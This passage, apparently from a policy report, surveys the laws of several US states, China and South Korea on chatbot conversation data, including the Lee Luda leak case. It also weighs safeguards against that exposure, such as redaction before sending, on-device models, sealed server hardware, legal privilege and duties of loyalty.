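The California Consumer Privacy Act covers larger businesses and all kinds of personal information, including a user's mention of unpaid rent. It mostly lets adults object instead of requiring companies to ask first. Californians can tell a company to delete their data, stop selling it, or stop sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different services. They can also limit some uses of "sensitive" information, which includes health, sex life and immigration status but not ordinary debts. That right doesn't apply to information a company collects without aiming to infer characteristics about the person, which could matter a great deal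 for chat logs.

AB 1008, a 2024 amendment, extends the definition of personal information to AI systems that can output it, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. If a chatbot could repeat someone's message about their rent, that person could argue that their right to deletion covers the trained model.

People can sue under the California privacy act only after certain data breaches. The state's attorney general and privacy agency enforce the rest. California also treats some apps that market mental health services as health care providers under its medical confidentiality law, which gives their users more protection than HIPAA does.

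### What the state chatbot laws say about data

Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Few of the laws that have passed do much about conversation data. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four themes shared by laws in 12 states: telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

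Utah's law on mental health chatbots, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), is the clearest exception. A supplier may not sell users' input or identifiable health information, or share it with third parties, except in a few cases. For example, it may share health information with a contractor that the chatbot needs to work, but both companies must then follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if HIPAA covered them.

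The supplier also may not use what people type to decide whether to show them an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. This rules out both contextual and profile-based advertising, except for ads for the chatbot itself. The supplier can still show clearly labeled ads that don't depend on the user's input. The rule covers everything the user types, whether it's about unpaid rent or panic attacks.

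The law's exceptions apply only to health information. Read literally, they let a supplier send a user's remark about panic attacks, but not one about rent, to an outside company that runs its model. Legislators probably didn't intend that. The law doesn't limit how long a supplier can keep conversations or stop it from training its own models on them.

Utah's law covers a generative chatbot only if its conversations resemble confidential talks with a therapist and either the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A companion app that promises only friendship may fall outside the law, and a general assistant probably does, even if the user tells it the same things they would tell a therapy chatbot.

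| Law | In force | Main rule on data | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utah, mental health chatbots** | May 7, 2025 | No sale of input, tight limits on sharing, no ad targeting | The state, with fines up to $2,500 per violation |
| **New York, first companion law** | November 5, 2025 | None on the use of conversations | The attorney general |
| **California, SB 243** | January 1, 2026 | None on the use of conversations | Anyone injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
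| **New York, second companion law** | January 1, 2027 | Providers must delete age data after checking it | The attorney general |
| **California, SB 1119** | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Long-term memory off by default for children | The state, and children who suffer actual harm under parts of the law |

SB 1119 comes closest to regulating how a companion app retains users' secrets. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), operators must also assess whether a new chatbot could intrude on children's privacy. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* adds that the law restricts advertising and data use and lets only a parent change some default settings.

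Operators that admit children have to determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Few companies will want to switch off memory for adults, so most will probably check ages. On websites, this could mean analyzing a face or a government ID, so adults might have to hand over additional personal information before they confide anything. California's proposed rules also allow cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

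New York's second law, signed on October 28, 2026, addresses the same problem by requiring companies to delete age data after using it. They must also offer a way to verify age without a government ID, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data.

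The other 2026 laws add more ways to sue than limits on data. Washington's chatbot law lets users sue in the same way as the state's health data act does, and Oregon's also sets damages in advance, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Both laws take effect in 2027. Similar laws in Idaho and Nebraska take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Legislators have considered stronger data rules. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* listed proposals to ban the sale of chat logs, bar companies from using users' input for ads and restrict training on minors' data. A Michigan bill would restrict training as well as data collection or sharing. It has passed one chamber but isn't law.

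Congress hasn't passed a chatbot privacy law. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill on age verification and chatbots, is still a proposal. It had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously by the end of April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

### China's rules for emotional chatbots

China regulates how emotional chatbots get people's secrets and what they do with them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on December 27, 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15.

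China's rules for AI companions cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't offer such interaction. The law firm also thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to companies based outside China. An assistant that regularly comforts its users might be covered, since coverage depends on what the service provides.

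Article 16 contains the main data rules. A provider can't give interaction data to a third party unless the law allows it or the person clearly agrees. It must also let users copy and delete their chat history. To train a model on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information, it needs the user's separate consent, so agreement to the general terms isn't enough.

The draft was stricter on training, requiring separate consent to use any interaction data, even a conversation about gardening. Under the final rule, the provider first has to decide which remarks are sensitive. China's personal information law defines sensitive information by the harm its misuse could easily cause, and gives medical details and financial accounts as examples. The panic attacks in the invented message clearly qualify. The unpaid rent might too, which would give it more protection than it gets under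 Article 9 of the GDPR.

The final version weakened the training rule but broadened a rule on conversation. The draft barred services from coaxing out "classified and sensitive" information. Article 8 of the final rules bans content that draws out private or personal information, which seems to cover chatbots like the ones in Zhan's trial that kept asking for users' details.

The scope of this ban depends on what its verbs mean. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) renders them as "induces or solicits", which could cover a friendly question about a user's job. The Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) uses a word for obtaining something by fraud, which suggests a narrower ban on trickery. The narrower reading is more practical, because an AI companion could hardly hold a conversation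 if every personal question were illegal.

The rules also ban excessive flattery that makes users dependent and damages their real relationships, and they prohibit providers from making emotional dependence a goal of the service. These provisions apply to adults as well as children. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

Other duties require providers to know more about their users. Providers must ask for an emergency contact or guardian, look for signs of extreme distress, and alert that person if a user's life is in danger or the user faces a major financial loss. This could save a life, but it also means that software has to monitor private conversations and that a relative may learn what a user confessed.

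Fines under China's rules range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000) and apply only in serious cases or when a company refuses to fix a problem. Regulators can also order a service to close. If a company has broken China's personal information law as well, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

### Lee Luda

In the South Korean case of Lee Luda, a company used people's secrets to build a friendly chatbot, whereas in the experiments on warmth, researchers tested whether such chatbots lead people to reveal secrets.

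Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, ran two apps called Text At and Science of Love. Users uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service, and paid for an analysis of how a partner or love interest felt about them. The other person in the conversation, a co-owner of the messages in Petronio's terms, usually had no say.

In December 2020 Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion sentences from the uploaded conversations of some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It had also collected about 100 million sentences from these conversations that women in their twenties had written, and the software picked Luda's replies from this collection.

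Luda could sound affectionate because real women had written its lines, often to people they were close to. This also made leaks easy, because Luda was built to repeat what people had written, while today's chatbots repeat private text only if they have memorized it. More than 750,000 people used Luda within about three weeks. Some saw what looked like real names and addresses in its replies, and others complained about its hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021. The company had also posted sample conversations on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with some first names and places still in them.

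On April 28, 2021, Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned using data to develop "new services", but the commission found that people who wanted advice about their love lives couldn't have expected this to mean a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had processed details of people's sex lives without separate consent, collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' permission, and failed to destroy the data of people who had left.

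The Korean decision's reasoning matters more than the fine because many AI companies describe training as a way to improve or develop their services, and the decision shows that a regulator may not accept such a phrase as permission for any later product. Scatter Lab's case was unusually clear, though, because moving messages from a dating app to a public chatbot is a bigger change than using chats with a chatbot to improve that same chatbot.

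Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a model that wrote its own sentences. About 250 people had sued the company, and in June 2025 a Seoul court awarded some of them between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (about $75 to $300). Even the lowest award was hundreds of times the fine per user, but only plaintiffs who could show that the company had mishandled their data received one.

The commission has since paid more attention to what people type into chatbots. In March 2024 it told OpenAI, Google and other developers to make clear that human reviewers may read users' messages. In 2025 it found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent the text of Korean users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent. DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app from Korean app stores, and it restored the app after changing its practices.

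South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI. It does little to regulate what happens to their conversations, so the privacy law that regulators used against Scatter Lab remains the main protection.

### Regulating the data, its use, the product or the conversation

Washington's health data act regulates a type of data, so it covers what the user says about panic attacks in the invented message, but not about rent, whether the user is talking to a companion, a general assistant or a shopping bot. Companies must separate health remarks from everything else, which is difficult when one sentence contains both.

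Utah's advertising rule regulates how data is used, so a supplier doesn't have to decide how sensitive each remark is. But the rule applies to only one kind of product, so a user who moves the same conversation from a therapy bot to a general assistant probably loses the protection. Legislators could combine the strengths of the two laws by banning ads based on personal conversations with any chatbot. At present, someone in the United States who tells a general assistant about unpaid rent depends mostly on the company's promises, the FTC and whatever rights to object their state provides.

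China's ban on drawing out personal information regulates the conversation itself. It addresses the concern about warm chatbots most directly, but it is also the hardest approach to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company sold a chat log more easily than whether a question like "How are you coping?" was meant to comfort the user or to collect data.

US states have mostly limited their rules on manipulative behavior to minors, perhaps partly because a company could argue that restricting what its chatbot says to adults violates the constitutional right to free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character AI's maker, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts haven't settled the question. Companies could also challenge rules on data use. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds,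 a Vermont law that limited the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, and a company could try the same argument against Utah's limits on advertising.

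## Ways to reduce exposure while keeping the warmth

Making a chatbot cold would probably do little to stop users from sharing sensitive information. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the cold versions made people only slightly less comfortable sharing personal information. Coldness can also hurt users. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the month, 15.8% felt worse afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Most other safeguards let the chatbot stay warm and instead limit what information it receives, what the company keeps or who can use that information.

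### What people gain by confiding

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding helps less when the listener is a machine. They asked some participants to talk about a worry and how it made them feel, and others to describe their schedule for the day. They told some people in each group that their partner was a chatbot and the rest that it was a person. In fact a person wrote every reply because chatbots couldn't yet respond well enough, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*.

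People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood afterwards than those who described their schedule. The benefit and the amount they disclosed were the same whether they believed they were talking to a person or a chatbot. But *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the sample as 98 people, or about 25 in each of the four groups, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

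Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, made a similar comparison with 279 people, using replies that an AI had actually written. Stress and loneliness fell about equally whether people thought they were venting to an AI or to a human. Because everybody vented, the comparison doesn't show how much of the relief came from venting and how much from a short break.

People may not need a listener to benefit from disclosing their thoughts. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* cites a meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies in which disclosing thoughts improved well-being. In many of those studies, people wrote by themselves, and the average benefit was small. A paper diary might therefore provide some of the same relief without giving a company a copy.

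The evidence on longer use is less encouraging. In Kirk's trial, warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than cold ones after each chat, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and there was no measurable difference in emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, though no worse than a group who had talked to the AI only once.

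*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports better results from a six-week trial of Flourish, an app built to support well-being. 58% of participants mentioned improved well-being when asked what using the app was like. The researchers couldn't rule out that feeling supported by any app would have produced some of the effect.

The benefit may also depend on wanting to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. The AI did clearly better than the human only among people who had preferred it. But 70.1% of those who talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person, so one conversation may lead to more confiding even among people who hadn't preferred an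 AI.

Telling a chatbot more can also improve its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out necessary details.

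Missing details explain only part of the gap, because people also ignored correct suggestions. The models are also old now, and the participants were acting out someone else's illness. Still, a chatbot can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. A good safeguard would keep symptoms in the message and remove the patient's name, which the chatbot usually doesn't need.

### Warnings and redaction before sending

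Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built and tested a copy of ChatGPT's interface that opens a panel when the user tries to send a message containing a name, an email or street address, a phone number, a Social Security number or a date of birth. The user can replace each item with a label or a fake version or, for addresses and birth dates, keep only a general part such as the state or year. They can also send the message unchanged. The detector runs in the user's browser, so the chatbot company receives nothing while the user decides.

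Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as searching a lease and drafting emails, first without the panel and then, a few days later, with it. They didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody replaced personal details with labels or fake ones or opened the privacy settings. With the panel, three students anonymized everything it flagged, five anonymized some of it and two sent it all unchanged. Four also started cutting details before they pressed send, and five used at least one privacy setting that the panel pointed out.

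The students mostly kept what they thought the chatbot needed. One left names in because a summary of emails would make no sense without them. Convenience also mattered. One student said they normally wouldn't bother, but clicking a button was easy.

The researchers deliberately built the panel to ignore health and financial details, to see whether students would protect those themselves. Only one student tried, while four others noticed unflagged details, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were some, but did nothing. Because the panel ignores these details, the invented message about panic attacks and unpaid rent would go through without a warning. A better detector could flag the panic attacks, but users who want help with them still have to mention them.

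This was a small study, and everybody used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. The students also handled documents the researchers had supplied, not their own secrets. It is unclear how long such lessons last. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, notes that earlier studies of these tools looked at short-term awareness rather than lasting knowledge.

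A larger experiment suggests that people need specific advice on what to edit. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterward, one group couldn't edit their answers, another could edit them freely, and a third could edit them with AI suggestions for removing or generalizing identifying details. The suggestions cut identifying details by 41.2% without a significant loss in answer quality. With free editing, the number of identifying details rose by 2.6% because some people added more.

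Both editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that a tool works. The editing also came after the interview, so it could protect people from whoever read the transcript later, but not from the company running the model, which had already received the original.

Some people say they protect sensitive information without such tools. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28.8% of those who used chatbots at work said they didn't use them with sensitive information, and another 22.3% said they always altered it first. The students' behavior is a reason to treat these answers cautiously.

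### Temporary chats and questions about memory

A temporary chat isn't used for training, but a court could still order the company to preserve the copy it keeps for a short time. Users also have to choose a temporary chat before they start typing. A company could instead let them convert a conversation partway through, with the same deletion deadline. The chatbot could offer this, in its usual warm tone, when somebody first mentions something like panic attacks.

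Memory could work similarly. Before saving a health detail, the system would ask, "Should I remember that you have panic attacks?" and save it only if the user said yes. This would prevent the unrequested entries that audits found in ChatGPT's memory, but the original conversation would stay in the log. Asking would be harder with OpenAI's newer background system, because the question would have to come when a sensitive fact is about to enter the user's profile, perhaps days after the conversation.

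Users might lose little by declining memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. Those whose chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations found it no more useful than those whose chatbot remembered nothing. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.16 a day without memory and 0.25 a day with it, although people didn't report disclosing more. Five days is too short to judge a feature that may matter most after months.

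Akbulut's team tested memory itself but didn't test asking users for permission before saving something sensitive. No published experiment appears to have tested that, or switching to a temporary chat mid-conversation.

### A model on the user's own device

If the model runs on a phone or laptop and the app sends nothing out, no company receives the conversation. A court or a thief would need the device or a backup of it to read the conversation, though investigators have often taken chat logs from people's own devices.

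The main limit is memory. Developers can compress a model so that each weight takes up half a byte:

8 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

70 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes

A recent phone might just be able to run the smaller model. The larger one, the size of the model in Kirk's trial, needs an expensive computer, and users can't run the best commercial models themselves. A small model can still sound kind, since Ibrahim and colleagues needed only a few thousand rewritten replies to make models warmer. It is more likely to lack knowledge, so a user worried about rent might get a sympathetic reply that is wrong about eviction law.

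An app can run its model locally and still contain trackers. People who want the privacy of a local model need an app that works with the internet switched off, which they can easily test.

### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware is meant to combine a large model on a company's server with some of the privacy of a local one. The server processes the message in readable form but is built so that the company's own staff can't look inside. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, works roughly like this:

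1. The phone asks which servers are available. Each server has a security chip that signs a fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public list of software that Apple has released. Apple can add to the list but can't secretly change old entries, and outside researchers can inspect the software.
3. If the fingerprint matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can open it. Apple's other machines can pass it along but can't read it.
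4. A relay run by another company forwards the request, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.
6. The server then deletes the request. Staff have no remote login that would let them watch, and each restart creates new storage keys, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

In this design, the phone sends data only to servers running listed software, and there is no log for the company to train on, use for ads or give to a court. Under an ordinary privacy policy, users have to trust that staff won't look at their data.

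The check proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless, so someone competent has to inspect it. Users also have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published the TEE.fail attack, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from similar Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data center's owner has. The researchers didn't attack Apple's chips.

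The protection also covers only requests sent to those servers. If a user lets Siri pass a question to ChatGPT, OpenAI processes it under its own terms. A copy of the conversation may remain on the phone, where an app or another person could read it.

A companion could run this way and still remember its user. The phone would store encrypted memories and send the relevant ones with each message. But nobody at the company could review a conversation in which a user seemed suicidal, so any safety checks would have to run automatically inside the sealed server or on the phone.

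### Rules for the conversation itself

A chatbot can respond warmly without asking for details it doesn't need. To the user with panic attacks and unpaid rent, it might say that losing a job is frightening and ask whether the landlord has sent a formal notice, because the answer affects what to do next. It has no reason to ask for the landlord's name or the user's diagnosis. Banning all personal questions would go too far, because users sometimes leave out information the chatbot needs. In 7 of the 16 medical conversations that started with too little information, users added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot had asked.

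Some evidence suggests that companies could drop unnecessary personal questions without losing what users like. Shi and colleagues reanalyzed the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues and found that the chatbot's validation, affection and empathy predicted that people would later prefer an AI for personal matters. Of the 13 user and chatbot behaviors they studied, only asking for personal information predicted neither a preference for AI nor a move away from humans. This is a correlation, and no trial has yet compared two equally warm chatbots that differ only in whether they ask for personal information.

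A chatbot should not promise secrecy that its maker can't provide. Many people already assume their chats are secret. In Shi's experiments, people who chose the AI expected it to be more confidential than a human stranger, by about half a standard deviation. If a user asks "Is this just between us?", a warm and honest answer might be, "I'm glad you told me. This chat is saved, though, and the company can read it in some cases. Would you like to switch to a temporary one?" Cox and colleagues tested a chatbot that promised to forget, but not one that accurately explained, without being asked, what would happen to the text. An honest explanation might lead some people to leave the chat, including some who need help.

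Some users want to set the level of empathy themselves, and ChatGPT already has a warmth setting. Kirk's results suggest that users would lose little in the long run by turning it down. People rated the warm versions as no more helpful than the cold ones, and the warm versions' lead in how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions. The privacy gain would probably be small too. Kirk's team assigned the level of warmth, so the trial can't show what happens when users choose it.

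A company that wants less reciprocal disclosure could cut the chatbot's invented confessions first and keep the sympathy. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (Meng and Dai, 2021) describes an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a partner. The partner's self-disclosure helped only alongside support. A chatbot that talked about itself without offering support relieved less stress than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all.

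### A legal privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Under a full privilege, the user could refuse to let a court see the conversation. Courts have so far disagreed about how existing privileges apply to chatbots, so a legislature would probably have to create a new one. It would also have to decide whether the privilege covers every chat or only those in which the user seeks medical, legal or emotional help.

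Supporters can point out that people increasingly use chatbots because they can't afford a professional. Someone who pays a therapist can keep an admission out of court, but someone who tells a free chatbot the same thing probably can't.

The usual justification for a legal privilege doesn't fit chatbots well. When the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996, it reasoned that patients wouldn't speak freely without one, so courts would lose little evidence by granting it. People already speak freely to chatbots without a privilege, and many don't know that a court can get the text. A new privilege would therefore keep a great deal of existing evidence out of court, including evidence of abuse or fraud. It could also help AI companies resist demands for logs when people harmed by their chatbots sue. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving the privilege to the user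 alone, with an exception for claims against the company.

A privilege also wouldn't stop the company from training on the conversation or using it to sell ads.

### A duty of loyalty on providers

A duty of loyalty would address those uses. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea into a duty not to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust the company.

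Under such a duty, a chatbot could comfort the user who is behind on rent, but its maker couldn't use that information to sell them an expensive loan. The duty would also apply to the chatbot's design. A company that chose the friendlier of two personalities because it drew out more data for advertisers would breach the duty, even if every user had accepted the terms of service. The duty therefore fits the problem of warmth better than rules about particular types of data do.

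Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to a loyalty duty in 2019, before Khan led the FTC. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. A company funded by targeted advertising also has a conflict of interest at the center of its business, whereas a doctor may only sometimes be tempted to order an unnecessary test. Khan and Pozen argued that a loyalty duty would either be too weak to change much or require a different business model, and that lawmakers who want a different model should say so directly. Lawmakers could respond by attaching specific bans to the duty, such as a ban on ads based on personal conversations, but those bans might then provide most of the protection.

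### Which safeguard works against whom

The table assumes that each safeguard works as designed. "Thieves" covers both hackers and people who steal a device.

| Safeguard | The company | Trackers | Advertisers | Courts | Thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redaction before sending** | Never gets what the user removes | Same | Same | Same, unless the device has the original | Same, unless the device has the original |
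| **Temporary chat** | Keeps the text briefly, no training | Little leaked in one small test | No ads in ChatGPT | Protects after deletion, unless a court orders preservation | Protects after deletion |
| **Asking before saving a memory** | Still has the log | No protection | Keeps the fact out of memory-based ads | Little protection | Little protection |
| **Model on the device** | Gets nothing | Protects if the app contains none | Get nothing if the app sends nothing | Need the device or a backup | Need the device or a backup |
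| **Sealed hardware** | Can't read the text | Protects only if the app contains none | Get nothing from the server | Find no log on the server | Find no log on the server |
| **Fewer unneeded questions** | Gets fewer details | Fewer details to leak | Fewer details to use | Fewer details to find | Fewer details to steal |
| **Honesty about confidentiality** | Gets less if the user holds back | Same | Same | Same | Same |
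| **Lower warmth setting** | Probably little change | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| **Legal privilege** | No protection | No protection | No protection | Strong protection, with exceptions | No protection |
| **Duty of loyalty** | Limits how it uses the text | Would probably bar many | Would limit targeting | No protection | Little protection |
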